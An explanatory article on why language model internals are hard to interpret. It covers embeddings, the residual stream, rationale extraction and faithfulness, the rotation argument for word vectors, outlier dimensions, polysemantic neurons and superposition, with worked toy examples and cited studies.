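# Why the internals of language models are hard to read, and how the input words behind a decision are identified

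## How a text model stores words as numbers, and what a rationale is

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a trained machine learning model gives the outputs it does. The difficulty with text starts when a neural network converts words into long lists of numbers, which it needs in order to compute. Training, not a programmer, determines these numbers, and hardly any of them come with a label. Some researchers study what each number, or each pattern of several, represents. Others identify which input words led to a given decision. These words are called a *rationale*, or highlight, and the methods for finding them are called rationale extraction.

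### From words to vectors

Before a model processes a film review such as "not bad, enjoyable", a small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of openly available models whose list has 151,669 entries. Common words usually have their own token, while rare ones break into several pieces. The review probably becomes four tokens: three words and a comma.

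Each token on the list has its own row in a large table. That row is the token's *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token when it enters the model. Each number is called a *coordinate*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, gives 7,168 coordinates per embedding for the Pro version and a list of about 128,000 tokens, which makes a table of about 900 million numbers. The row for "bad" is the same in every text, so at this point it does not reflect the "not" in front of it.

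Context comes in through the layers. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which pass the embeddings through a stack of similar layers, 61 of them in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 64 in Qwen3-32B. At every token position the model holds one vector, and the vector at a position after a given layer is the *hidden state* there. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it, twice:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

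*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its description on this running sum, called the *residual stream*. The sum starts as the embedding, and every later part of the network takes its input from the sum and adds its output back.

Attention moves information between positions. In models that generate text, an attention head computes, for each position, a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and adds them up in proportion to the weights. The state at "bad" can therefore include information from "not", and the state at "enjoyable" can include information from both, but the state at "not" never receives anything from the words after it. After a layer or two, the vector at "bad" no longer represents that word alone.

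The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix to get a new, usually longer, list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The units in the middle are the *neurons*, and each has a single activation value per token. Ferrando and colleagues describe a neuron as having an input pattern, which the block compares with the current state, and an output vector, which the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. The block's output is the sum of these scaled output vectors. Qwen3's dense models use a gated variant, SwiGLU, in which the activation is the product of two such comparisons.

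Neurons and coordinates are easy to confuse because both are single numbers. A coordinate is one entry of an embedding or a hidden state. A neuron is a value in the middle of a feed-forward block, after the nonlinear function. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only in this sense, and the distinction affects what one can expect to read from each.

Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, has about 2.3 million neurons by the method in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which multiplies the number of layers (80) by the width of the middle list (28,672). Four tokens of a film review therefore produce more than nine million activation values. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of 385 separate blocks ("experts") with 3,072 neurons each. Only seven experts process any one token, so most of the layer's neurons are not used for that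 token.

The single running sum is a slight simplification for the newest models. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel vectors per position instead of one. Each layer receives a learned mixture of the four, and the model spreads the layer's output back over them. Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). At each step, it uses learned weights to combine the current block's running result with summaries of completed blocks and the original embedding. Most interpretability work assumes the simpler design, but the basic picture of vectors that accumulate contributions still applies to these models.

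After its last layer, the model has to convert a vector into an answer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method: rescale the final state at the last position, multiply it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and apply the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives next-token probabilities that add up to one. A classifier needs only one score per class. With two classes, "positive" and "negative", the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores and reduces to the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

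### Two different questions

Someone may want to know what a particular internal number means, for example, whether neuron 14,203 in layer 30 responds to negation, to film reviews, to both, or to nothing people have a word for. Someone else may instead want to know which words of the review made the model answer "positive".

Ferrando and colleagues divide the field in much the same way, separating methods that decode what a representation contains from methods that locate what was responsible for a particular prediction. The second group covers internal parts of the network as well as input words. Since every part adds its output to the same sum, one can split the final score precisely into contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding, if one treats the final rescaling as fixed. These contributions don't translate directly into contributions from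 input words, because the output of a head in layer 30, for example, already mixes information from several positions.

We can test how much a word matters without looking inside the model, by removing "bad" from the review, running the model again and measuring how much the probability of "positive" changes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods that explain a model after training, classes some of these methods as black-box because they only need to evaluate the model. In one of the survey's invented examples, a sentiment model reads the negative review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" and gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18. A developer would want to know which of those five words misled the model before looking for a remedy.

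A list of important words doesn't show how the model used them. "Bad" could matter because the model took it as criticism, or because it took "not bad" as praise, and the highlight would look the same. Madsen and colleagues place highlights at the low end of their scale of abstraction for a related reason, since a highlight can only point at specific tokens. They also list questions about a prediction that can't be answered from a highlight, such as which training examples influenced it or what small change to the input would break it.

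### Rationales

The case for settling for words goes back to a period before large language models. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a hidden state as they go. Those networks were already opaque. Lei and colleagues observed that a complex network reveals little about its internal workings and so offers little justification for a prediction, which is a serious defect in a field like medicine, where a prediction may decide a patient's treatment. Their proposal was to leave the network's numbers unexplained and have the system produce, next to each prediction, a piece of the input text to justify it. (They trained one part of the system to select words and another to predict from the selection.)

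Their example is a beer review that rates each aspect of the beer separately, with five stars for look and four for smell. A model that predicts the five stars for look should also pick out the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as its rationale. A rationale always goes with one particular output, so this one should leave out the later remarks about caramel, which belong to the smell rating.

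Lei and colleagues set two conditions. A person must be able to interpret the selected words, and those words alone must be enough to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. A computer can check the second condition. The first is harder to check, so they assumed that short selections are interpretable, and they favoured unbroken phrases over scattered words. This approach is reasonable for beer reviews, but less obviously so for a model whose behaviour depends on how distant parts of a long document fit together.

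The term has since widened. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven data sets for testing such systems, define rationales as "snippets that support outputs", and people marked the snippets in the data sets. The term therefore covers both the evidence a person would cite and the evidence a model supposedly used, which may differ. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, prefers "highlight explanation" and notes that such highlights typically come from methods applied to a finished model without changing or retraining it. Sun distinguishes them from explanations that a model writes in its own words, which may contain things that are not in the input. Here, a rationale is a subset of the input text offered as the reason for a prediction, whether a person or a program selected it.

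### Faithful and plausible

The words given as a rationale may not be the real reason for the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish two qualities of an explanation that earlier work had named but many papers confused. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

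Imagine a program that labels a review positive whenever it contains a comma. It would label "not bad, enjoyable" positive. Highlighting the comma would be a faithful explanation, but almost nobody would find it convincing. Highlighting "enjoyable" would be plausible but wrong, because the program would also label "dull, endless" positive. A user who saw only the review, the label and the highlighted "enjoyable" could not detect the error.

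Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but doesn't show this, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

An explanation can help people without describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that displays a heat map, shading each token by its supposed importance. The system shades random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the maps that shade content words, and their own decisions improve, even though the shading has no connection to how the model arrived at its answer. The example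 is extreme, but in milder cases too, any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, whether or not the explanations are true.

For the same reason, asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that if the raters knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues likewise treat agreement with human-marked rationales as evidence of plausibility only. They measure faithfulness separately, by changing the input and recording how the output changes.

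Jacovi and Goldberg do not think perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even a given kind of input, than keep producing counterexamples to show that methods are imperfect. They also identify, without endorsing it, an assumption behind the use of heat maps, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Words often do not contribute independently, as in "not bad", where "not" changes the effect of "bad".

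### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A toy model makes the difficulty concrete. Its only input is the review "not bad, enjoyable", or whatever remains of it after someone deletes words. Let *n*, *b* and *e* equal 1 when "not", "bad" and "enjoyable" are present, and 0 when they are absent. The comma plays no role. The classifier computes

score = 2*e* − 2*b* + 3*nb*

and the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

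probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities. "Enjoyable" raises the score by 2 and "bad" lowers it by 2. "Not" has no effect by itself, but "not" and "bad" together add 3, which more than cancels the penalty for "bad". For the full review, all three variables equal 1, so the score is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 and the probability of "positive" is 0.953.

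We know what every number in this formula means, which isn't true of a language model, with its hidden states and unlabelled neurons. Even so, it is not obvious how much each word contributed to the 0.953, because the formula gives 3 points to "not" and "bad" jointly and doesn't specify how to divide them.

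## Why one coordinate of a word vector has no fixed meaning

Unlike *b* in the toy classifier, coordinate 417 of an embedding has no meaning that someone chose for it. Training could still give it one, so that a high value meant "plural" or "about food". Researchers have looked for such coordinates since before transformers existed, but they found few in ordinary word vectors. There is a simple mathematical reason not to expect many.

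### The rotation argument

The argument is easiest to follow for word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), two methods that give every word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. Both learn two vectors per word. The model uses the *word vector* when the word is the one under consideration, and the *context vector* when the word turns up near another one. Training adjusts the numbers so that the dot product of a word vector and a context vector reflects how strongly the two words tend to occur together. (To get a dot product, multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results.)

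*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) points out that the training objectives of such models generally depend on the vectors only through these dot products. Any change that preserves all the dot products therefore preserves every prediction. Rotating all the vectors together is one such change, because a dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, and rotation alters neither.

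Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Take the word vectors for "good" and "film" and the vector of one context word, and turn all three by 45 degrees:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| "film" | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| context word | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| "good" · context | 2 | 2 |
| "film" · context | 1 | 1 |

Before the rotation, the first coordinate is nonzero only for "good" and the second only for "film". After the 45-degree rotation, both coordinates are nonzero for both words, and neither has an obvious label. The model performs exactly as well as before. The same is true for any other angle, so there are infinitely many equivalent versions, and the training objective doesn't favor the readable one.

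Training the same model twice has a similar effect. Zobnin shows that if two runs produce nearly the same angles between words, the vectors from one run must be close to a rotated copy of the vectors from the other. To check this, Zobnin trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with identical settings and listed the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each coordinate. The lists from the two runs had much more in common after Zobnin rotated each model onto its principal components, the axes along which the vectors are most spread out. Both runs had therefore learned much the same structure, but it did not lie along the original axes. The leading components were also fairly readable. In the published models Zobnin examined, some grouped surnames, and others grouped foreign words or fairy-tale characters.

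None of this forbids a coordinate from being meaningful by luck. How often that happens is a question for experiment.

### Testing whether people can read a coordinate

The usual experiment is the *word intrusion* test, which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues designed in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, statistical models that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. A participant sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one theme. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that theme but probable in another, so participants can't identify it just by its rarity. Most people spot "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right. The score is the share of participants who find the intruder. Chang and colleagues found that topic models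 that better predicted unseen text often had less readable themes.

For word vectors, researchers sort the vocabulary by its values on one coordinate and take the top four words. They add an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that list that ranks in the top tenth on some other coordinate. A random guess would pick the intruder from the five words 20% of the time.

Several groups used the test to compare ordinary, "dense" vectors with vectors designed to be more readable. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) made theirs sparse (mostly zeros) and non-negative. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) explains both constraints by the way people describe things, which is by a few properties the things have. Someone might mention Pittsburgh's bridges and erratic weather, but wouldn't add that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. The constraints also remove the freedom to rotate the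 vectors. In the table above, "good" loses its zero after the rotation and "film" gains a negative number, so a method that rewards zeros and forbids negative values would no longer treat the two versions as equal.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished vectors. They looked for a longer vector *a* and a table of directions *D* that minimise

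|*x* − *Da*|² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in *a*) + τ · |*D*|²

where *x* is the original vector. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original, the second pushes most entries of *a* to zero, and the third keeps the directions from growing. A GloVe vector of 300 numbers became one of 3,000, with 91% zeros. Subramanian and colleagues used a small neural network instead, with 1,000 hidden units that take values between 0 and 1. They trained it to reproduce the original vector from those units while penalising units that were active too often or stuck at in-between values. It was an early *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features out of a large set.

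| Study | Vectors | Coordinates tested | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | dense, four kinds pooled | 25 with highest variance, per kind | 57% |
| | sparse versions of these | 25 with highest variance, per kind | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | all 300 | 23% |
| | word2vec | all 300 | 26% |
| | Faruqui's method on GloVe | 300 of 1,000, at random | 28% |
| | Faruqui's method on word2vec | 300 of 1,000, at random | 42% |
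| | SPINE on GloVe | 300 of 1,000, at random | 68% |
| | SPINE on word2vec | 300 of 1,000, at random | 75% |

For dense vectors, Faruqui and colleagues reported 57%, but they tested the coordinates on which words differ most, which are probably the easiest to read. Subramanian and colleagues tested every coordinate and reported 23% and 26%. These lower figures are the better guide to a typical coordinate, and the GloVe figure is barely above guessing.

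SPINE beat the older sparse method by a wide margin, but the comparison somewhat favored SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues tuned their network with an automatic score for how coherent each coordinate's top words are, which is close to what the test measures, while Faruqui and colleagues had tuned theirs for word similarity. Making coordinates more readable can also make the vectors less useful. With 2,000 or more hidden units, SPINE's coordinates became even more readable, but the vectors did much worse in practical tasks. In the extreme case, each word has its own coordinate, so every coordinate is perfectly readable but the vectors no longer show which words are similar.

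Making word vectors sparse changes the vectors themselves, but *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) changes only the axes. It uses a technique that psychologists use to interpret questionnaires, which searches for a rotation that leaves each word and each coordinate with only a few large values. The top words on one randomly chosen coordinate of the original word2vec vectors were "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic". After rotation, the top words on one coordinate were "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet". The rotated vectors scored the same as the originals to three decimal places on the word-similarity and analogy tests, as expected from the rotation argument.

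Park and colleagues used a ratio of distances instead of asking people to find intruders. They divided the average distance between the intruder and the top five words by the average distance among those five. For word2vec vectors, the best rotation raised this ratio from 1.26 to 1.60. Human judges had found Faruqui's sparse vectors more readable than the originals, but they were less readable by this measure, at 1.09, so the ratio is at best a rough substitute for human judges.

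Zobnin scores a coordinate highly if similar words have similar values on it, and proves that the total score over all coordinates is the same for every rotation. By that measure, a rotation that makes some coordinates clearer makes others less clear. Park's ratio can still rise on average because it is calculated from only the top five words on each coordinate.

*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) automated the intruder test and found that axes from independent component analysis, another way of choosing new coordinates, were more readable than word2vec's own. Usually, only one end of an axis was readable. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) still treats word intrusion as the standard test. These results are about fixed word vectors, an older technology, whereas a transformer's embedding is only the starting value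 of its residual stream.

### Preferred axes in the residual stream

The rotation argument also applies to the residual stream, with little change. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) notes that every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes back to it through another. One can therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust those matrices to compensate, and get a network with the same outputs but completely different coordinates. This doesn't work for neurons, because the block applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately, and rotating them first would change the result. If the stream's axes are arbitrary, a feature should spread over all *d* coordinates, with roughly 1/√*d* of its magnitude in each, which is a little over 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 7,168 coordinates.

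In a given model, however, some coordinates have extreme values whatever the input. Researchers call them *outlier dimensions*. *BERT Busters* (2021) showed that disabling a few of them, less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, seriously damaged the performance of BERT, an earlier transformer. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked them to how often a token occurs in the training data.

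Newer models have them too. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, counted a value as a "massive activation" only if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median size of the values in the same vector. Of 24 models from eight families, 20 had at least one. Google's Gemma 3 27B reached about 696,000 in a vector with a median of 31, whereas the maxima of the Qwen3.5 models lay between roughly 100 and 1,000. Model size alone does not explain the difference, since one of those Qwen models also has 27 billion parameters.

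Elhage and colleagues tried to find out what breaks the symmetry. They measured how strongly a model's features line up with its coordinate axes using *kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the average squared deviation. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a hidden state should look like draws from a bell curve, whose kurtosis is 3. A few huge values among many small ones push it far higher. In their 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was well above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same hidden states.

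They then checked possible causes of the outliers. The normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each layer, was one candidate because the standard version treats coordinates individually. They replaced it with a version that does not, and the outliers remained. They also considered rounding errors, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, but rotating a finished model hardly changed its accuracy.

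In the most informative experiment, Elhage and colleagues built rotations into training. In one model, they inserted the same fixed rotation between the residual stream and every layer, so the layers computed in one set of axes and passed information along in another. This model learned as well as the original. The outliers disappeared from the residual stream but remained in the axes the layers computed in. In another model, every reading and writing step had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly vanished everywhere. A transformer evidently doesn't need preferred axes to work well, and the outliers seem to build up when all the layers share a set of axes during training.

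The remaining possible cause was the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Most transformers train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set the size of that weight's step. Adam therefore does not treat the axes in which the weights are stored the same way as other directions. Elhage and colleagues thought this was the most likely cause but said they had not tested it directly.

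Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Attention to Activation* by training versions of GPT-2 with different optimizers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which keeps only the squared-gradient average, and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent, which keeps no such averages. Plain descent also learned the slowest and ended with the worst predictions, so its low kurtosis could have reflected poor training. To rule that out, they built a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing the averages, and it removed the outliers without hurting performance. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) is consistent with this result. It compares several optimizers and finds the smallest extremes relative to the median with Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices together, though higher learning rates made the extremes larger for every optimizer.

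Researchers still disagree about whether the outliers serve a purpose. *S2D* (2026) treats their size as a preventable by-product of Adam-type training. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reaches a different view, based on an experiment that gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The outliers formed again inside the new channel, at a fixed coordinate of the first token, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made them stronger. They should have disappeared if they were a symptom of the residual stream serving too many functions.

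These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kaul and colleagues distinguish outliers that appear at all token positions from the most extreme ones, which appear at the first token, and the protected-channel experiment concerns the second kind. That experiment also changed the architecture, while Kaul and colleagues changed the optimizer. A network might benefit from having one very large value, and the optimizer might be the reason that value falls on a single coordinate. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the normalisation and feed-forward weights of one layer, and the residual stream then carries them to later layers. On any of these accounts, the coordinate's value is large whatever the text is about, so it is a poor guide to the text's meaning.

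### Directions instead of coordinates

Rotation changes the coordinates of the vectors but keeps the information in them. In the two-dimensional example, "good" had a value of 2 along the direction (1, 0), and "film" had a value of 0. The 45-degree turn moves this direction to (0.71, 0.71). The dot product of the rotated "good" with the rotated direction is still 2, and for "film" it is still 0. A direction can therefore have a stable meaning even when no single coordinate does, provided one knows where it points.

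Finding the right direction is difficult. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for the directions that distinguish singular from plural in Pythia-70M, a small open model. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32 times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and they found features for "plural noun" and "generate a plural verb".

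A label like that could be mistaken, so Solinsky and Pakhomov tested it by intervening on the model. After "the men in the park", the model should continue with a plural verb such as "are". When they removed the plural features from the hidden state at "men", the model produced singular verbs instead, and the reverse intervention also worked. The corresponding singular features had a weaker effect. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of a mark, rather than using two opposite marks. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results.

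Some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M failed this test. They don't affect the verb, so a direction can carry information about number without influencing the choice between "is" and "are". Researchers also have no agreed mathematical test of whether an autoencoder has found the units the model uses, and Solinsky and Pakhomov concede that this remains a matter of human judgment.

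## Why one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs

We cannot rotate the neurons' axes freely, as we can those of the residual stream, because the feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to the neurons' values. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose two neurons receive the values (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), and ReLU does not change it. Rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the block passes on a different result.

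In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that the nonlinear function singles out in this way a *privileged basis*. When a feature has a neuron to itself, the network can use that neuron's threshold to filter out weak signals without disturbing other features. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Some neurons in networks that recognise images reliably detect curves, a finding researchers supported with several independent kinds of test. But another neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. Most neurons in language models seemed to be polysemantic.

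### Early evidence from language models

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can mislead. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the sentences that most activated individual units. For unit 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia collection opened with a date and reported an event. In the top sentences from novels, people took documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A label based on any one collection would have seemed convincing but failed on the next. The units they examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

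These units were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at a marker that opens every text. They were not neurons in the strict sense, and the rotation argument gives little reason to expect such coordinates to mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions in the same space. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80% of those for coordinates, but in only 14% of lists of ten random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the resemblance changes with the collection. The experiment is therefore better evidence against interpreting a unit from its top-ten list than against neurons having a single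 meaning.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, studied feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small. For each neuron, Foote gathered up to 100 texts that produced at least 75% of its maximum activation. Foote then multiplied the vector entering the feed-forward block by the neuron's input weights, entry by entry, to find which parts of the vector the neuron reacted to, and grouped the texts by how similar these products were. One neuron's texts fell into six groups, some of them related. Another neuron had two behaviours, one almost 50 times as common as the other. Someone reading 20 of that neuron's texts at random would miss the rarer behaviour about two times in three.

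In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To find out how interpretable a typical neuron was, one member of the team scored a sample without knowing which items were neurons. This annotator saw examples ranging from weak to strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons look coherent when only the strongest are shown. The score reflected the annotator's confidence in an explanation and how well it fitted both the neuron's activations and its effect on the next token. Items that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable to the team. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis.

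*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) automated the work of explaining neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on particular tokens. Each explanation's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 explanations, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

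Low scores don't prove that the neurons were unreadable, because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and more capable explaining models scored higher on average. High scores don't prove that the explanations were right either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates by this standard. Interventions on the neurons also showed little or none of the effect that the explanations implied.

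How neurons represent features also varies by layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven models. Early layers represented many of these features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature of the context.

### Superposition

Features have a reason to line up with neurons, so polysemantic neurons need an explanation. Most researchers explain them by *superposition*. A model could use far more features than it has neurons, and most of these features are rare. Hardly any tokens, for example, refer to Martin Luther King. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *m*. If the network gives each feature one of these nearly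 perpendicular directions, it can store many more features than it has neurons, though with some overlap. Each feature then involves several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several features.

Elhage and colleagues built a small network to see whether training would produce this arrangement. Its input *x* is a list of feature values, each of them zero most of the time and otherwise somewhere between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then restore it:

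*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The matrix *W* compresses the list to *h*, its transpose *W*ᵀ expands *h* back to the original length, and *b* is a list of learned constants. Column *i* of *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction that represents feature *i*. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on features designated as more important.

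The restored value of feature *i* is

ReLU(|*W*ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ + sum over the other features *j* of (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

The sum in the middle is the *interference* from other active features. Without it, the network could restore every feature perfectly by giving each direction a length of 1. The interference vanishes if the directions are all at right angles to each other, but there are more features than such directions. The network must therefore trade the benefit of storing another feature against the interference this causes.

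How many features a network stores depends on how rare they are. A network with two numbers to store five features kept only the two most important when it was trained on features that were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

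An example with two features sharing one number shows why rarity matters. Let *W* = [1, −1] and *b* = 0, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The network recovers the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*).

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h* | Restored *x*₁ | Restored *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme recovers each feature intact when it is active alone, but loses both when both equal 1. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active 0.25% of the time and at least one is active 9.75% of the time. The scheme therefore fails in about 2.6% of the cases where at least one feature is active.

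The alternative is to use the number only for the first feature, with *W* = [1, 0], which loses the second feature every time it occurs. If the features take only the values 0 and 1, the average squared error is then 0.05, compared with 0.005 when they share the number. If each feature is active with probability *p*, the error is *p* without sharing and 2*p*² with sharing, so sharing is better when the features are active less than half the time.

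This works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the network would restore (1, 0) as (1, −1), the average error would be 0.10, and a dedicated number would be the better choice. So while nonlinearity favors features that line up with neurons, it also removes much of the interference that would otherwise make overlapping features too inaccurate.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying how rare the features were and how important the second one was. The best solution changed abruptly from ignoring one feature to storing both in opposite directions, and their calculations predicted the same jump. They wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Their experiment shows that superposition can arise in training, but doesn't establish the stronger claim that superposition explains the neuron for citations and Korean text. The experimental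 result still stands, but Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), and Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), now dispute the stronger claim's implication that individual neurons are unreadable.

### Designing models with readable neurons

One response is to change the architecture so that sharing neurons pays less. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function with

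SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

where *x* is the list of values for all neurons in a layer and the multiplication is entry by entry. Because softmax makes the neurons compete, a strong value suppresses weaker ones. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), nearly unchanged. A signal of equal length spread evenly over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its former length. A feature therefore survives better if it has its own neuron.

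People who didn't know which model a neuron came from could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of the neurons in SoLU models and 35% in ordinary ones, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller, but adding a normalisation step after it recovered the lost performance. Normalisation rescales the whole list of activations to a standard size, so it can enlarge the spread-out signal that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some features survived this way, unnoticed at low activations. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to find by hiding others. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for superposition, since a model that needs to share neurons between features should perform worse when sharing is blocked and recover when it is possible again.

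Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in such models because it needs combinations of neurons, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example of one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in that context, but only ⅓ in the other three. Its average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model can give the correct token a probability of ½ in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training for next-token prediction will tend to produce it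 even without superposition. After this result, they gave up on purely architectural solutions.

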